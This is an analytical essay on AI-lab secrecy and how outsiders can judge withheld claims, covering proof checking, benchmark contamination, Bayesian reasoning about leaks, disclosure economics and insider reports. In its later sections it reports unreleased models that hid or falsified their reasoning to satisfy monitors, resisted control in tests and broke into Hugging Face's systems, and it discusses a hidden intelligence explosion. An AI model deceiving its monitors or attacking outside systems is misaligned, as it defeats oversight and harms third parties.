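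Mathematicians could be this confident because of how Lean works. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions or steps already proved, regardless of who wrote the step or why. People still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem and adds no hidden assumptions, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. They must also trust the kernel, but it is short, and thousands of other proofs rely on it.

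A proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone wrote a Lean file that defined "prime" as "odd number", the kernel would accept a proof, because every even number is the sum of 1 and another odd number. The proof would be valid but wouldn't settle the conjecture. A mathematician could spot the problem in a minute by reading the definition, however long the rest of the file was. AGMAI therefore recommends a separate file that states only the theorem, so that a program can confirm that the long proof establishes exactly that statement.

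A developer can hide how it found a machine-checked proof without making the theorem any less certain. But if it also hides the proof file, as OpenAI did with Yang–Mills until November, only insiders can check the proof.

Secrecy about the method leaves claims about how results were produced in doubt, even when the results themselves can be checked. Sutherland was ready to believe the Riemann proof after running the code, but was much more cautious about OpenAI's statement that a single AI agent had solved most of its October problems from a single prompt. He advised people to treat that statement as unverified until the company released the model and others could repeat the results. The manuscripts might be entirely correct and the account of how the model produced them might still be wrong, and checking the Lean files would not reveal the error.

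### FrontierMath and its undisclosed funding

A capability score is a claim about how a model behaved, so it has the weakness that Sutherland saw in OpenAI's account. FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, illustrates the problem. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 with hundreds of new problems, and the best models at the time solved under 2% of them. Epoch had good reason to keep nearly all the problems secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model on the answers.

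On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Around the same time Epoch added an acknowledgement to its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know this until January, when a contributor complained on the discussion site LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

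Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but access matters because training on leaked answers can raise a score, and readers can't detect this from the score alone. Suppose a model can solve 30% of a test's problems without having seen the answers, and its developer trains it on the answers to a random 10% of the problems. It gets those right and solves 30% of the rest, for a total of 37%. On problems the developer has never seen, the same model would score about 30%, which is why Epoch wanted to hold some problems back.

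When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, below the main figure OpenAI had reported in December. OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and Epoch was using an updated set of problems, so the gap does not prove that anyone cheated. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower figure close to Epoch's. Outsiders could list these explanations but not check them, because they could not rerun the original test.

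Until December, the partnership was withheld from readers without acknowledgement. Readers knew they could not see the problems and could allow for that, but they did not know to ask who could see them.

### Early gains and later decay

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that secrecy also damages an organisation slowly. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from cherished errors, which powerful people defend for the sake of money, politics or prestige. In open science, critics attack a cherished error at conferences and in journals, but in a secret project they have to win the argument inside the organisation without help from outside experts, and rank may count for more than evidence there. Secrecy also lets managers hide waste and favouritism, and their staff may come to see this as normal.

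By this account, an organisation that has only recently become secretive should do well, because its staff learned their habits doing open research. Kantrowitz thought this helped to explain the success of American secret research in the Second World War. Leaders may keep the secrecy long after it has stopped helping, because the gains come early and are visible to everyone inside, while the failures accumulate unnoticed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be at the early stage, since many of their senior researchers trained when AI researchers published nearly everything.

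One of Kantrowitz's few examples concerned Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Inman had objected to public research on codes because it might show other countries that their own codes were weak. Kantrowitz pointed out that this worry makes sense only if a few mathematicians working in the open could find things that foreign governments' secret programmes had missed. If so, they might also find things that the NSA had missed. But secret research has sometimes been well ahead of public research. IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, by the mid-1970s, but academics did not publish it until around 1990.

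Neither example shows an organisation getting worse over time, which is what Kantrowitz needed to establish. The NSA and the large defence contractors have worked in secret for decades without an obvious decline, although bigger budgets could have masked one. Private companies also count against his claim, since most develop their products in secret and many do well. This is probably because customers discover the faults once a product is on sale. AI companies get this correction for the models they release, but much less for models they use only internally or for safety tests that nobody outside can repeat. If Kantrowitz was right about decay, it should appear first in those models and tests.

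The mathematics of 2026 covers too short a period to show how secrecy affects the detection of errors, but a longer record could. If OpenAI disclosed with every release how many comparable problems its model had failed to solve, as AGMAI asked, and kept a public log of corrections, outsiders could compare later releases with the three withdrawals and 14 revisions of October 2026. They would also need to know how many of the manuscripts anyone had read.

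## Is missing evidence a mark against a theory?

Outsiders form theories about laboratory work they cannot see, for instance that a company has a far stronger model than it admits. When nobody can produce evidence for such a theory, sceptics count that against it, while believers reply that the company is hiding the evidence. Either side can be right, depending on why the evidence is missing.

### Hidden, not yet available, or out of reach for ever

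Sometimes evidence is missing because someone is hiding it. OpenAI's staff knew how large GPT-4 was, for example, but the company left the figure out of its report. Such evidence can still come out through a leak, a lawsuit or a change of policy.

In other cases nobody has the evidence yet. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists had no instrument sensitive enough to detect one until 2015. AI companies themselves often lack the evidence. According to OpenAI's essay on perplexity, it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Before OpenAI trained its models, no whistleblower could have revealed what they would do.

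Some evidence can never be obtained. Light leaving the most distant galaxies today will never reach Earth, because the space in between is expanding too fast. Nobody can rerun 2019 to find out whether people would have misused GPT-2 if OpenAI had released the full model in February. Hidden evidence can also be lost permanently if a company deletes the records of a test.

People are bad at telling evidence that can never be obtained from evidence that isn't available yet. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. Within about 25 years, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen were identifying chemical elements in the Sun from its light.

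### Popper and Deutsch on theories nobody can test

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He meant this to separate science from other kinds of thinking, and a theory that fails the test can still be true. The ancient Greeks who believed in atoms had no way to test the idea, but they were largely right.

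Popper pointed out that no test can refute a bare claim that something exists, since the thing might be somewhere people have not looked. "Some laboratory has a secret breakthrough" is a claim of this kind, which a leak could confirm but no search could refute. By Popper's standard it is unscientific, though it may be true and a government may still have good reason to prepare for it. "This company has a model that can design a working computer chip unaided, and will sell access to it by March" is a scientific claim, because it would be refuted if the company were not selling access by then.

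He also distrusted changes that save a theory from a failed prediction by making it harder to test. Suppose a believer predicts a leak by the summer and, when none comes, decides that the company's security must be better than anyone thought. No evidence could count against the new version. If the believer says instead that the company moved the project to a separate building in May, a reporter could at least check that.

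The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation must be hard to vary as well as pass tests. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth is testable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which anyone in Australia could refute. But its defenders could easily change the details to fit that evidence. The explanation that seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary, because changing one part of it spoils the rest.

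For the same reason he rejects explanations that declare part of the world to be beyond understanding. If that were so, no account of that part could be better than the account that Zeus rules there. (Deutsch accepts that some things are unknowable in advance, such as the content of future discoveries, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it.)

"They are hiding it too well for anyone to see" is very easy to vary, since someone could use the same words to defend a claim that the laboratory had cured ageing. But a theory about secrecy becomes harder to vary as it specifies what the company has, who knows about it, why they keep quiet and what they lose by doing so. Deutsch's objection is therefore strong against someone who says there could never be any evidence, but much weaker against someone who says that particular people have it in a particular place.

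### How much silence should count

Scientists often say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober tested that slogan in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) by asking how probable the absence of evidence would be under each of two rival theories. The ratio of those probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the absence favours one theory over the other.

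One of Sober's examples is the fossil record. Suppose an intermediate form certainly existed if two species share an ancestor, and had a 10% chance of existing if they do not. Suppose also that fossils are so rare that a form that existed would have only a 1% chance of being found. Finding one is then ten times as probable if the species share an ancestor (1% against 0.1%), but finding none is almost equally probable either way (99% against 99.9%). The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore strictly false, but it is good practical advice because the missing fossil is such weak evidence against common ancestry.

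Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a theory after new evidence, works the same way for a laboratory. Let *b* be the probability, before anyone listens for leaks, that the laboratory has a hidden breakthrough. Let *k* be the chance that a real breakthrough would leak over some period, and *f* the chance of a false leak if there is no breakthrough. If nothing leaks, the probability becomes

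*b*(1 − *k*) / [*b*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose the prior *b* is 20%, the false-leak rate *f* is 2%, and a real breakthrough would leak with probability 90%. The numerator is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the denominator is 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.804, so the absence of a leak lowers the probability of a breakthrough from 20% to about 2.5%.

| Chance that a real breakthrough leaks | Belief after silence | Belief after a leak |
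|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% | 92% |
| 50% | 11.3% | 86% |
| 10% | 18.7% | 56% |

A theory that predicts silence thus loses little probability when silence follows, but it also gains little. Even if the theory made a leak impossible, silence would raise its probability only from 20% to 20.3%, because laboratories with nothing to hide are nearly always silent too. Treating the lack of leaks as a sign of an effective cover-up ignores those laboratories.

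The two sides of such a dispute may agree that the evidence is missing and disagree only about *k*. It helps to settle *k* before looking for the evidence, because it is tempting to lower *k* afterwards.

Each additional month without a leak can strengthen the evidence against a secret breakthrough. If a real breakthrough had a 10% chance of leaking each month, and false leaks never happened, a 20% prior probability that the breakthrough exists would fall to 6.6% after one silent year and 2% after two. This assumes the risk of a leak stays the same each month. But a company that has kept a breakthrough secret for a year is probably good at keeping secrets, so the second year of silence should lower the probability less than the first.

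### Adding "and they are hiding it"

A believer can retreat to the version of the theory that silence weakens least, but it is easy to overlook that this version was less probable than the whole theory to begin with. Suppose a company with a breakthrough is equally likely to guard it well, with a 10% chance of a leak, or badly, with a 90% chance. The 20% prior then consists of 10% for a well-guarded breakthrough and 10% for a badly guarded one. After silence, these become 10.2% and 1.1%, so the total probability of a breakthrough falls from 20% to 11.3%.

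Silence favours the well-guarded version over the other by nine to one. But a believer who now says "of course, they guard it well" cannot start that version at a prior of 20% and arrive at the 18.7% in the table. "There is a breakthrough and they guard it well" is more specific than "there is a breakthrough", so its prior must be lower.

In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), Brian Keeley was more sympathetic to believers than Popper's criterion would suggest. He observed that neutrinos are very hard to detect but don't try to avoid physicists, whereas the people behind Watergate did try to avoid investigators. When powerful people have a motive to deceive, it is reasonable to expect some of the evidence to be missing or misleading, and Keeley did not think that alone made a theory bad.

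He objected that a believer's doubt has to spread. Each time an investigation finds nothing, the believer must add the investigators to the list of people who are lying or have been fooled. After enough years, the list includes so many officials, journalists and scientists that the believer has little reason left to trust anyone about anything.

Hiding a breakthrough at an AI company might at first require only one research team to keep quiet. If the company used it for years, the theory would also require silence from the finance department, the suppliers of computing power, outside evaluators and former employees who now work for rivals. Keeley's argument is therefore stronger when the supposed secret is older and larger, and weak against the claim that a few people kept quiet for six months.

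### Why a silent company may have bad news

Companies also choose what to say about themselves, and outsiders can learn from that choice. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument now called unravelling, which holds that silence may be impossible to maintain.

Suppose ten companies have safety scores from 1 to 10. Each can prove its score for free, and customers know that every company has one. If all ten kept quiet, customers would assume each had the average score, 5.5, so the companies with scores of 6 or more would do better to publish. Customers would then assume that a silent company scored 3, the average of the remaining scores, so the companies with 4 and 5 would publish. The company with 3 would publish next, then the one with 2. Only the company with 1 would stay silent, and customers would infer its score from its silence.

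Unravelling would make disclosure laws unnecessary in AI, but it depends on conditions that AI companies often fail to meet. One is that disclosure costs little. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing costs 0.1. A company with score *t* gets *t* − 0.1 if it publishes. If only companies with lower scores stay silent, customers assume a silent company scores *t*/2, so that is what it gets by staying silent. The two amounts are equal at *t* = 0.2, so the bottom fifth of companies stay silent. However, *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that every company may still disclose despite the cost, if no company's cost exceeds the value of what it has to show and outsiders assume the worst of any company that stays silent.

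Evidence also goes out of date. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models people who hold accurate observations of something that keeps changing. It finds that those with fresh observations pay to certify them, while those whose observations are old enough stay silent. An AI company may likewise stay silent because its last thorough safety test was on an earlier version of its model, even if it has found nothing alarming.

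The argument also assumes that everyone wants to push opinion in the same direction, which *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) notes is untrue in many settings. An AI company may want investors to think its unreleased model is extraordinary and regulators to think it is manageable. Disclosure may also hurt a company more when the news is better, because rivals can learn more from a better method. For instance, OpenAI kept quiet about its early reasoning result in 2023. A company may therefore be silent about its capabilities because it is either far behind or far ahead.

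### When outsiders don't know whether there is anything to hide

It is easiest for a company to stay silent when it might have nothing to disclose. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this possibility stops unravelling. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that a company can prove what it knows but cannot prove that it knows nothing.

Let quality again run evenly from 0 to 1. With probability *q* a company has measured its quality and can prove the result. Otherwise it has no result. Companies with results above some threshold *t* publish them, and the others join the companies that never ran a test. The silent group then contains

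- companies with no result, a share 1 − *q* of the total, with an average quality of ½;
- companies hiding a result below *t*, a share *qt* of the total, with an average quality of *t*/2.

Outsiders estimate the quality of a silent company as the average of the whole group, which is [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*]. A company whose result is exactly *t* must gain nothing by switching between publishing and hiding it, the condition from which *The Kind of Silence* (2022) also derives Dye's threshold. The estimate therefore has to equal *t*. Rearranging gives

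*qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0.

| Chance that a company has a result (*q*) | Threshold (*t*) | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When only half of companies have run a test, a company with a poor result can stay silent and pass for one that hasn't run it. As companies become more likely to have a result, they become less selective about what they disclose, and when all of them are certain to have one, Grossman and Milgrom's full-disclosure result applies. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) contrasts this pattern with its own model, in which better-informed people can become more selective.

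To interpret a developer's silence, an outsider should therefore find out whether the developer has run the test. For example, once Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the missing model card gave outsiders more reason to suspect bad news than if the company had said nothing, although Google may simply not have written up the results. Dye's model also suggests that legislators could make poor results much harder to hide just by requiring companies to list the tests they had run, without giving the results.

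### How people read silence

All these models assume that people draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guess was high, so by the unravelling argument senders should report every number except perhaps 1.

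Senders reported high numbers and hid low ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high when a sender said nothing. Jin and colleagues also asked senders what they expected receivers to do. These expectations were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld.

Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s, makers of low-fat salad dressing generally printed the fat content on the bottle, and makers of the fattiest dressings mostly did not. The economist Alan Mathios found in 2000 that the fattiest dressings lost market share once the law required labels. Customers had apparently not worked out that a missing label usually meant a fattier dressing. VoxEU, an economics site, concludes from work of this kind that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's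 silence implies.

The receivers trusted too much when they did not get repeated feedback. Outsiders usually lack such feedback about AI companies. They seldom learn what a company withheld, so they have few chances to correct their assumptions. Rivals and large investors may judge silence better, since they have more money at stake and know people inside the companies.

People who follow AI closely may also make the opposite mistake. A player who guesses 1 whenever the sender says nothing will be too pessimistic if some senders never saw a number. Someone who assumes that missing test results must have been disastrous will often be wrong about companies that never ran the test.

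### A secret intelligence explosion

The most serious theory about hidden AI research concerns what the mathematician I. J. Good, in 1965, called an "intelligence explosion". If machines became better than people at designing machines, they could design still better ones, and their abilities might grow extremely fast. A company with such machines could become enormously powerful within months, and outsiders might not find out until afterwards.

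A company would have the usual competitive and national-security motives to keep the project secret, and might also fear that the government would halt it or take it over. The company would depend less on public releases, because its best models would be more valuable for doing research than for answering customers' questions, and it could fund itself by selling weaker ones.

An AI company might also need fewer people to keep quiet. A small group of scientists could direct thousands of AI agents, which don't go home or change jobs. The company could read everything the agents wrote and erase their memories, a degree of control that a totalitarian state would struggle to achieve over human researchers. It could also use other AI systems to watch its remaining staff for signs of whistleblowing.

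Sceptics reply that an intelligence explosion would be hard to hide because it would be one of the largest industrial projects in the world. Satellites can photograph data centres, investors want to know what they are paying for, and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to place a spy inside. These objections have possible answers. Most of the buildings would exist before the explosion began, and a data centre running secret research looks the same from above as one serving ordinary customers. Foreign spies who found out might tell only their own government.

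The idea of an obedient AI workforce has looked weaker since July 2026, when unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders may discover an agent that attacks them, however carefully the developer watches its staff.

Outsiders might not believe staff who did raise the alarm, because AI companies and their admirers make so many large claims that a true one can sound like advertising. In November 2023 Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* might be a breakthrough. The project was probably an early form of the work that led to OpenAI's first reasoning model ten months later, but outsiders spent much of that time arguing about whether the report was significant.

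False leaks make a real leak weaker evidence, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Assume the same prior of 20% and a 90% probability that a real breakthrough would leak. If 2% of laboratories without a breakthrough produce a false leak, a leak raises belief to 92%. If 30% of them do, it raises belief only to 43%. A company with something to hide would therefore benefit from frequent exaggerated rumours, whether or not it started them. To convince outsiders, a whistleblower would probably need records, such as the model's logs or a large set of internal messages.

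Late in 2026 there was public evidence of faster progress, at least at OpenAI. The company's perplexity graph shows a steep acceleration that year. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. It also says that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, and that a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Thezvi reads the graph as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Thezvi doubts this, but accepts that the company tested its models on rather little data.

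OpenAI's publication of a graph of its own acceleration counts somewhat against a secret explosion there, because a company trying to conceal one would be unlikely to publish such a graph. OpenAI could have disclosed a small acceleration to distract people from a large one, but adding that claim to save the theory is the sort of repair that both Popper and Deutsch warned about.

### How long secrets last

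The dispute depends on *k*, the chance of a leak, which the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate from history. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), he assumed that each of the *N* people who know a secret has the same small probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year is *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. He took the chance of exposure within *t* years to be 1 − e^(−*φt*).

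Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee experiment, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. PRISM involved about 30,000 people over six years and gave the lowest rate, roughly 4 exposures per million people per year. The FBI case involved about 500 people over six years and gave a rate 60 times higher. Even at the lowest rate, a secret shared by more than about 2,500 people has at least a 5% chance of coming out within five years. Grimes assumed that 411,000 people would have known if the Moon landing had been faked, in which case the secret would have had a 95% chance of coming out in under four years.

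Newspapers used his results to mock conspiracy theories, but the formula somewhat supports believers when it is applied to an AI company. These are the chances of exposure within one year.

| People who know | At the PRISM rate | At the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 51% |

If 1,000 people knew about a breakthrough and leaked at the higher rate, a year of silence would lower an outsider's estimate of the probability that it happened from 20% to only 17%. If 50 people knew, silence would barely change the estimate.

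There are good reasons to distrust these numbers. All three secrets came out, so Grimes had no examples of secrets that lasted, and his estimates of *p* may be too high. But he also counted everyone at the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM, which would make his lowest estimate too low. If only 1,000 people had known, the rate per person would be 30 times higher. The formula also gives strange results when many people know a secret. Because *φ* can never exceed 1, the chance that the secret comes out within a year can never exceed 63%, however many people share it.

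People also differ in how much they want to talk. Around 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes during the Second World War, and the public learned little about it until 1974. At the FBI rate, somebody would almost certainly have exposed it decades sooner. But the staff had signed the Official Secrets Act and believed in their work, whereas a researcher who thinks her employer may get everyone killed has a strong reason to talk.

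Some leaks at AI companies have happened without a whistleblower. In March 2026, a data leak exposed drafts describing Mythos before Anthropic was ready to announce it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning*. The drafts claimed that the model was far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. That month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely. Grimes's formula depends on the number of people who know a secret and has no separate term for files that a company fails to protect.

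### What insiders told Axios

Staff at AI companies have become more willing to talk. In June 2024, nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) reports that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage it, and that several current employees endorsed the group's open letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. In September 2026, three Anthropic researchers warned under their own names that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. One of them, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned, wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

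*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. They also said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

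Mills also reports that internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field. That level of ability is the main thing the theory of a secret explosion would predict once the explosion was well under way. The insiders described rapid progress and a loss of control, but their account is evidence against either company already having a superhuman model in November.

The strength of that evidence depends on who the sources were. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* points out that the report does not name the employees. Accounts from two dozen people who share offices and friends are not independent, and those who agree to speak to a reporter are likely to be more worried than their colleagues. They may also know only about their own projects. If a company confined its most important work to 50 people, thousands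 of its other employees could sincerely deny that the work existed.

Many staff were nonetheless worried. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of development, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). The signatories, who included Amodei and Pachocki, did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so their signatures do not confirm what the anonymous sources told Axios about particular models.

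The companies' replies are more useful as confirmation, because neither disputed the main claim. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Infobae adds that OpenAI had already said on 18 November that it was holding back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time. The withholding of stronger models had therefore been acknowledged. Axios mainly added the staff's opinion of those models and the claim that tests had gone badly.

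Calling something "too powerful to release" might be good advertising, and Coxon had felt he had to deny that his own warning was a marketing stunt. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time on the morning the report came out. Shares fall for many reasons, but a fall is not what one would expect from successful advertising.

The report should also change how outsiders interpret a lack of further leaks. If more than two dozen people will talk to one reporter about models that frighten them, the chance that a breakthrough widely known within a company would leak is probably closer to 90% than to 10%, so the absence of such reports is stronger evidence than it was in 2023 that nothing more dramatic has happened. This doesn't apply to a project that only a few people know about, or to a company that responds to the leak by telling its staff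 less.

Model releases have given outsiders another check, since a company that sells its best model after a few months can hide the model's abilities only for that long. Some insiders now want the strongest models to stay inside the companies. Business Today describes a compromise that would give outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics, and notes researchers' warnings that internal testing is risky too. Outsiders could then see that a product worked well without knowing how much better the model behind it was. A company whose research had stalled might sell products very similar to those of a company that was years ahead.

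## How a withheld claim can be made credible

Some companies and researchers want the public to believe their claims about research they will not publish. They have to offer evidence, but the most convincing evidence is often what they have the best reason to withhold.

### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen described three paradoxes that make it hard to argue convincingly that AI could wipe out humanity. He believed in the danger but doubted that his arguments would change anyone's mind.

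Describing each step is the most direct way to show that a catastrophe is possible, but a description detailed enough to convince a sceptic may also be detailed enough to follow. Nielsen's example is an antimatter bomb. Few people will worry if someone speculates that an AI might find a cheap way to make one. Tested instructions would convince everybody, but would also let some people build the bomb. People who fear AI therefore keep their scenarios vague, and critics dismiss the scenarios for being vague. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain about this and understood his frustration, but thought the vagueness was something to "celebrate and preserve".

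The second paradox is that an argument strong enough to change what people do can look like a false alarm afterwards. If someone around 1940 had proved that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, governments would probably not have built the bomb, and the atmosphere would have been safe.

Nielsen's third paradox is that if people can describe a route to disaster in detail, it doesn't need superhuman intelligence, since people thought of it. A critic can therefore reject a scenario either because it lacks detail or because, once detailed, it doesn't need an AI.

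According to Nielsen, these obstacles exist whether the fear is justified or "total baloney", and they also hinder good arguments that AI is safe. He thinks this helps explain why AI experts so often side with their friends, whereas physicists quickly settled whether time slows down for moving clocks. But the paradoxes explain only why good evidence might be missing, and someone with a false theory can give the same explanation.

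### Secret grounds and a higher standard

People who support a policy on secret grounds may be mistaken, and outsiders cannot correct them. They may also gain from being believed. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying this would endanger national security. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When a daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified text in 2000, it described poor maintenance and said little about the equipment. An appeals court later declined to reopen the case, partly because details of how a B-29 worked might have been sensitive at the time. The Air Force may have been sincere, but the report was also embarrassing, and the judges had not checked whether security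 or embarrassment explained the refusal.

It is reasonable to hold people who withhold evidence to a higher standard in everything they can show. They can state their claim precisely enough for later events to prove it wrong, and explain how they reached it, who paid for the work and what would change their minds. None of this reveals the secret, and carelessness in the visible part of an argument is a reason to distrust the hidden part. A hurried or clumsy person with a true warning may fail to meet this standard, but without it anyone could win support for a policy just by calling the evidence too dangerous to publish.

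The dispute over open-weight models and bioterrorism illustrates the difference this makes. In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues asked volunteers to play terrorists who wanted to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The volunteers questioned Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and a copy whose safeguards the researchers had removed. The original mostly refused, but the researchers said the copy gave some volunteers nearly all the key information. They warned that future open models could give many people access to such viruses.

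The researchers could not responsibly publish everything the volunteers had learned, but critics could see a weakness in the study without those details. No group had attempted the task with only a search engine, so readers could not tell how much the model had added. Such a comparison group would have revealed nothing dangerous. RAND, an American research institute, included one in a study published in January 2024. Experts scored attack plans from teams with and without a language model, and RAND reported the scores but not the plans. It found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores.

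Those results are about models from 2023 and are weak evidence about today's. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models may give significant help to people seeking biological or chemical weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The company judged that the models did not reach its threshold for novel weapons, but it had just changed that threshold from AI that could "significantly help" such people to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The detailed test results may be too dangerous to publish, but the reasons for changing a threshold seldom are, so outsiders can fairly expect Anthropic to explain the change in full.

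Supporters of open models also point out that companies selling closed ones would profit from restrictions. That is a reason to examine the companies' evidence closely, but it does not make their claims false. Nielsen, who was not selling a model, also thought openness would make things worse in the long run, because people can easily remove a model's safeguards and too much power would be available to everyone.

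### Demonstrating a result without the method

A person can sometimes prove that a secret method works by using it in front of others. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia claimed that he could solve cubic equations, which almost nobody else could do. A rival, Antonio Fior, set him thirty problems, and Tartaglia solved them all without revealing his method. By his own account, he did so within two hours. Fior's choice of the problems mattered because Tartaglia could have prepared answers to his own. But all thirty were cubics of the same type, so the contest did not show that he could solve other types.

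In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to search for new medicines, reversed their software so that it looked for poisonous molecules. It proposed 40,000 in under six hours. They reported that these included the nerve agent VX and several other known chemical weapons, but they did not list the new molecules. Readers could recognise VX as a real danger, which made the rest of the claim more plausible. Nobody tried to make the new molecules, so the demonstration did not show that they could be made or would be as toxic as predicted.

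Demonstrating that a model is safe is much harder. Suppose a company lets visitors watch 300 randomly chosen runs and the model behaves well in all of them. That rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 1%. If the company runs the model a million times, the demonstration is still consistent with almost 10,000 failures. The model may also behave better when it can tell that somebody is testing it. If just knowing that a result is possible is an idea hazard, a successful demonstration gives away the secret.

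### Pointing to comparable public work

A developer can also support a claim that outsiders can't test by pointing to similar work that they can examine. Few people could test what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview, but the public release of GPT-5.5 showed that a language model could have roughly the abilities Anthropic had described. Outsiders could then believe that such abilities were possible without trusting the company.

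Public work shows that a claim is plausible, but not that the secret system does as much as its developer says. The developer also chooses the comparison, and may cite one published paper that supports its claim while ignoring several that do not. The closer the public work is to the secret, the more convincing the comparison, but the less reason there is to keep the secret. The developer may also create an attention hazard by telling readers which public papers are worth studying.

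### Publishing a hash first and the text later

In 1610 Galileo wanted credit for a discovery about Saturn before he was ready to announce it, so he sent other astronomers a Latin sentence with its letters scrambled. Months later he revealed the sentence, which said that he had observed the highest planet to be triple. The scrambled letters established that he had made the claim by that summer, but not that it was true. He had mistaken Saturn's rings, seen through a poor telescope, for two companions.

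Researchers can now do this more reliably with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash has 64 characters however long the text is. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash or to recover a long secret text from its hash. A laboratory could publish the hash of a secret report today and the report itself in 2028. Anyone could then run the function on the report and confirm that the result matched the hash published earlier.

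A reader may be able to guess a short text from its hash. If the secret is either "the model passed" or "the model failed", the reader can hash both sentences and see which result matches the published hash. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and later revealing the number along with the text.

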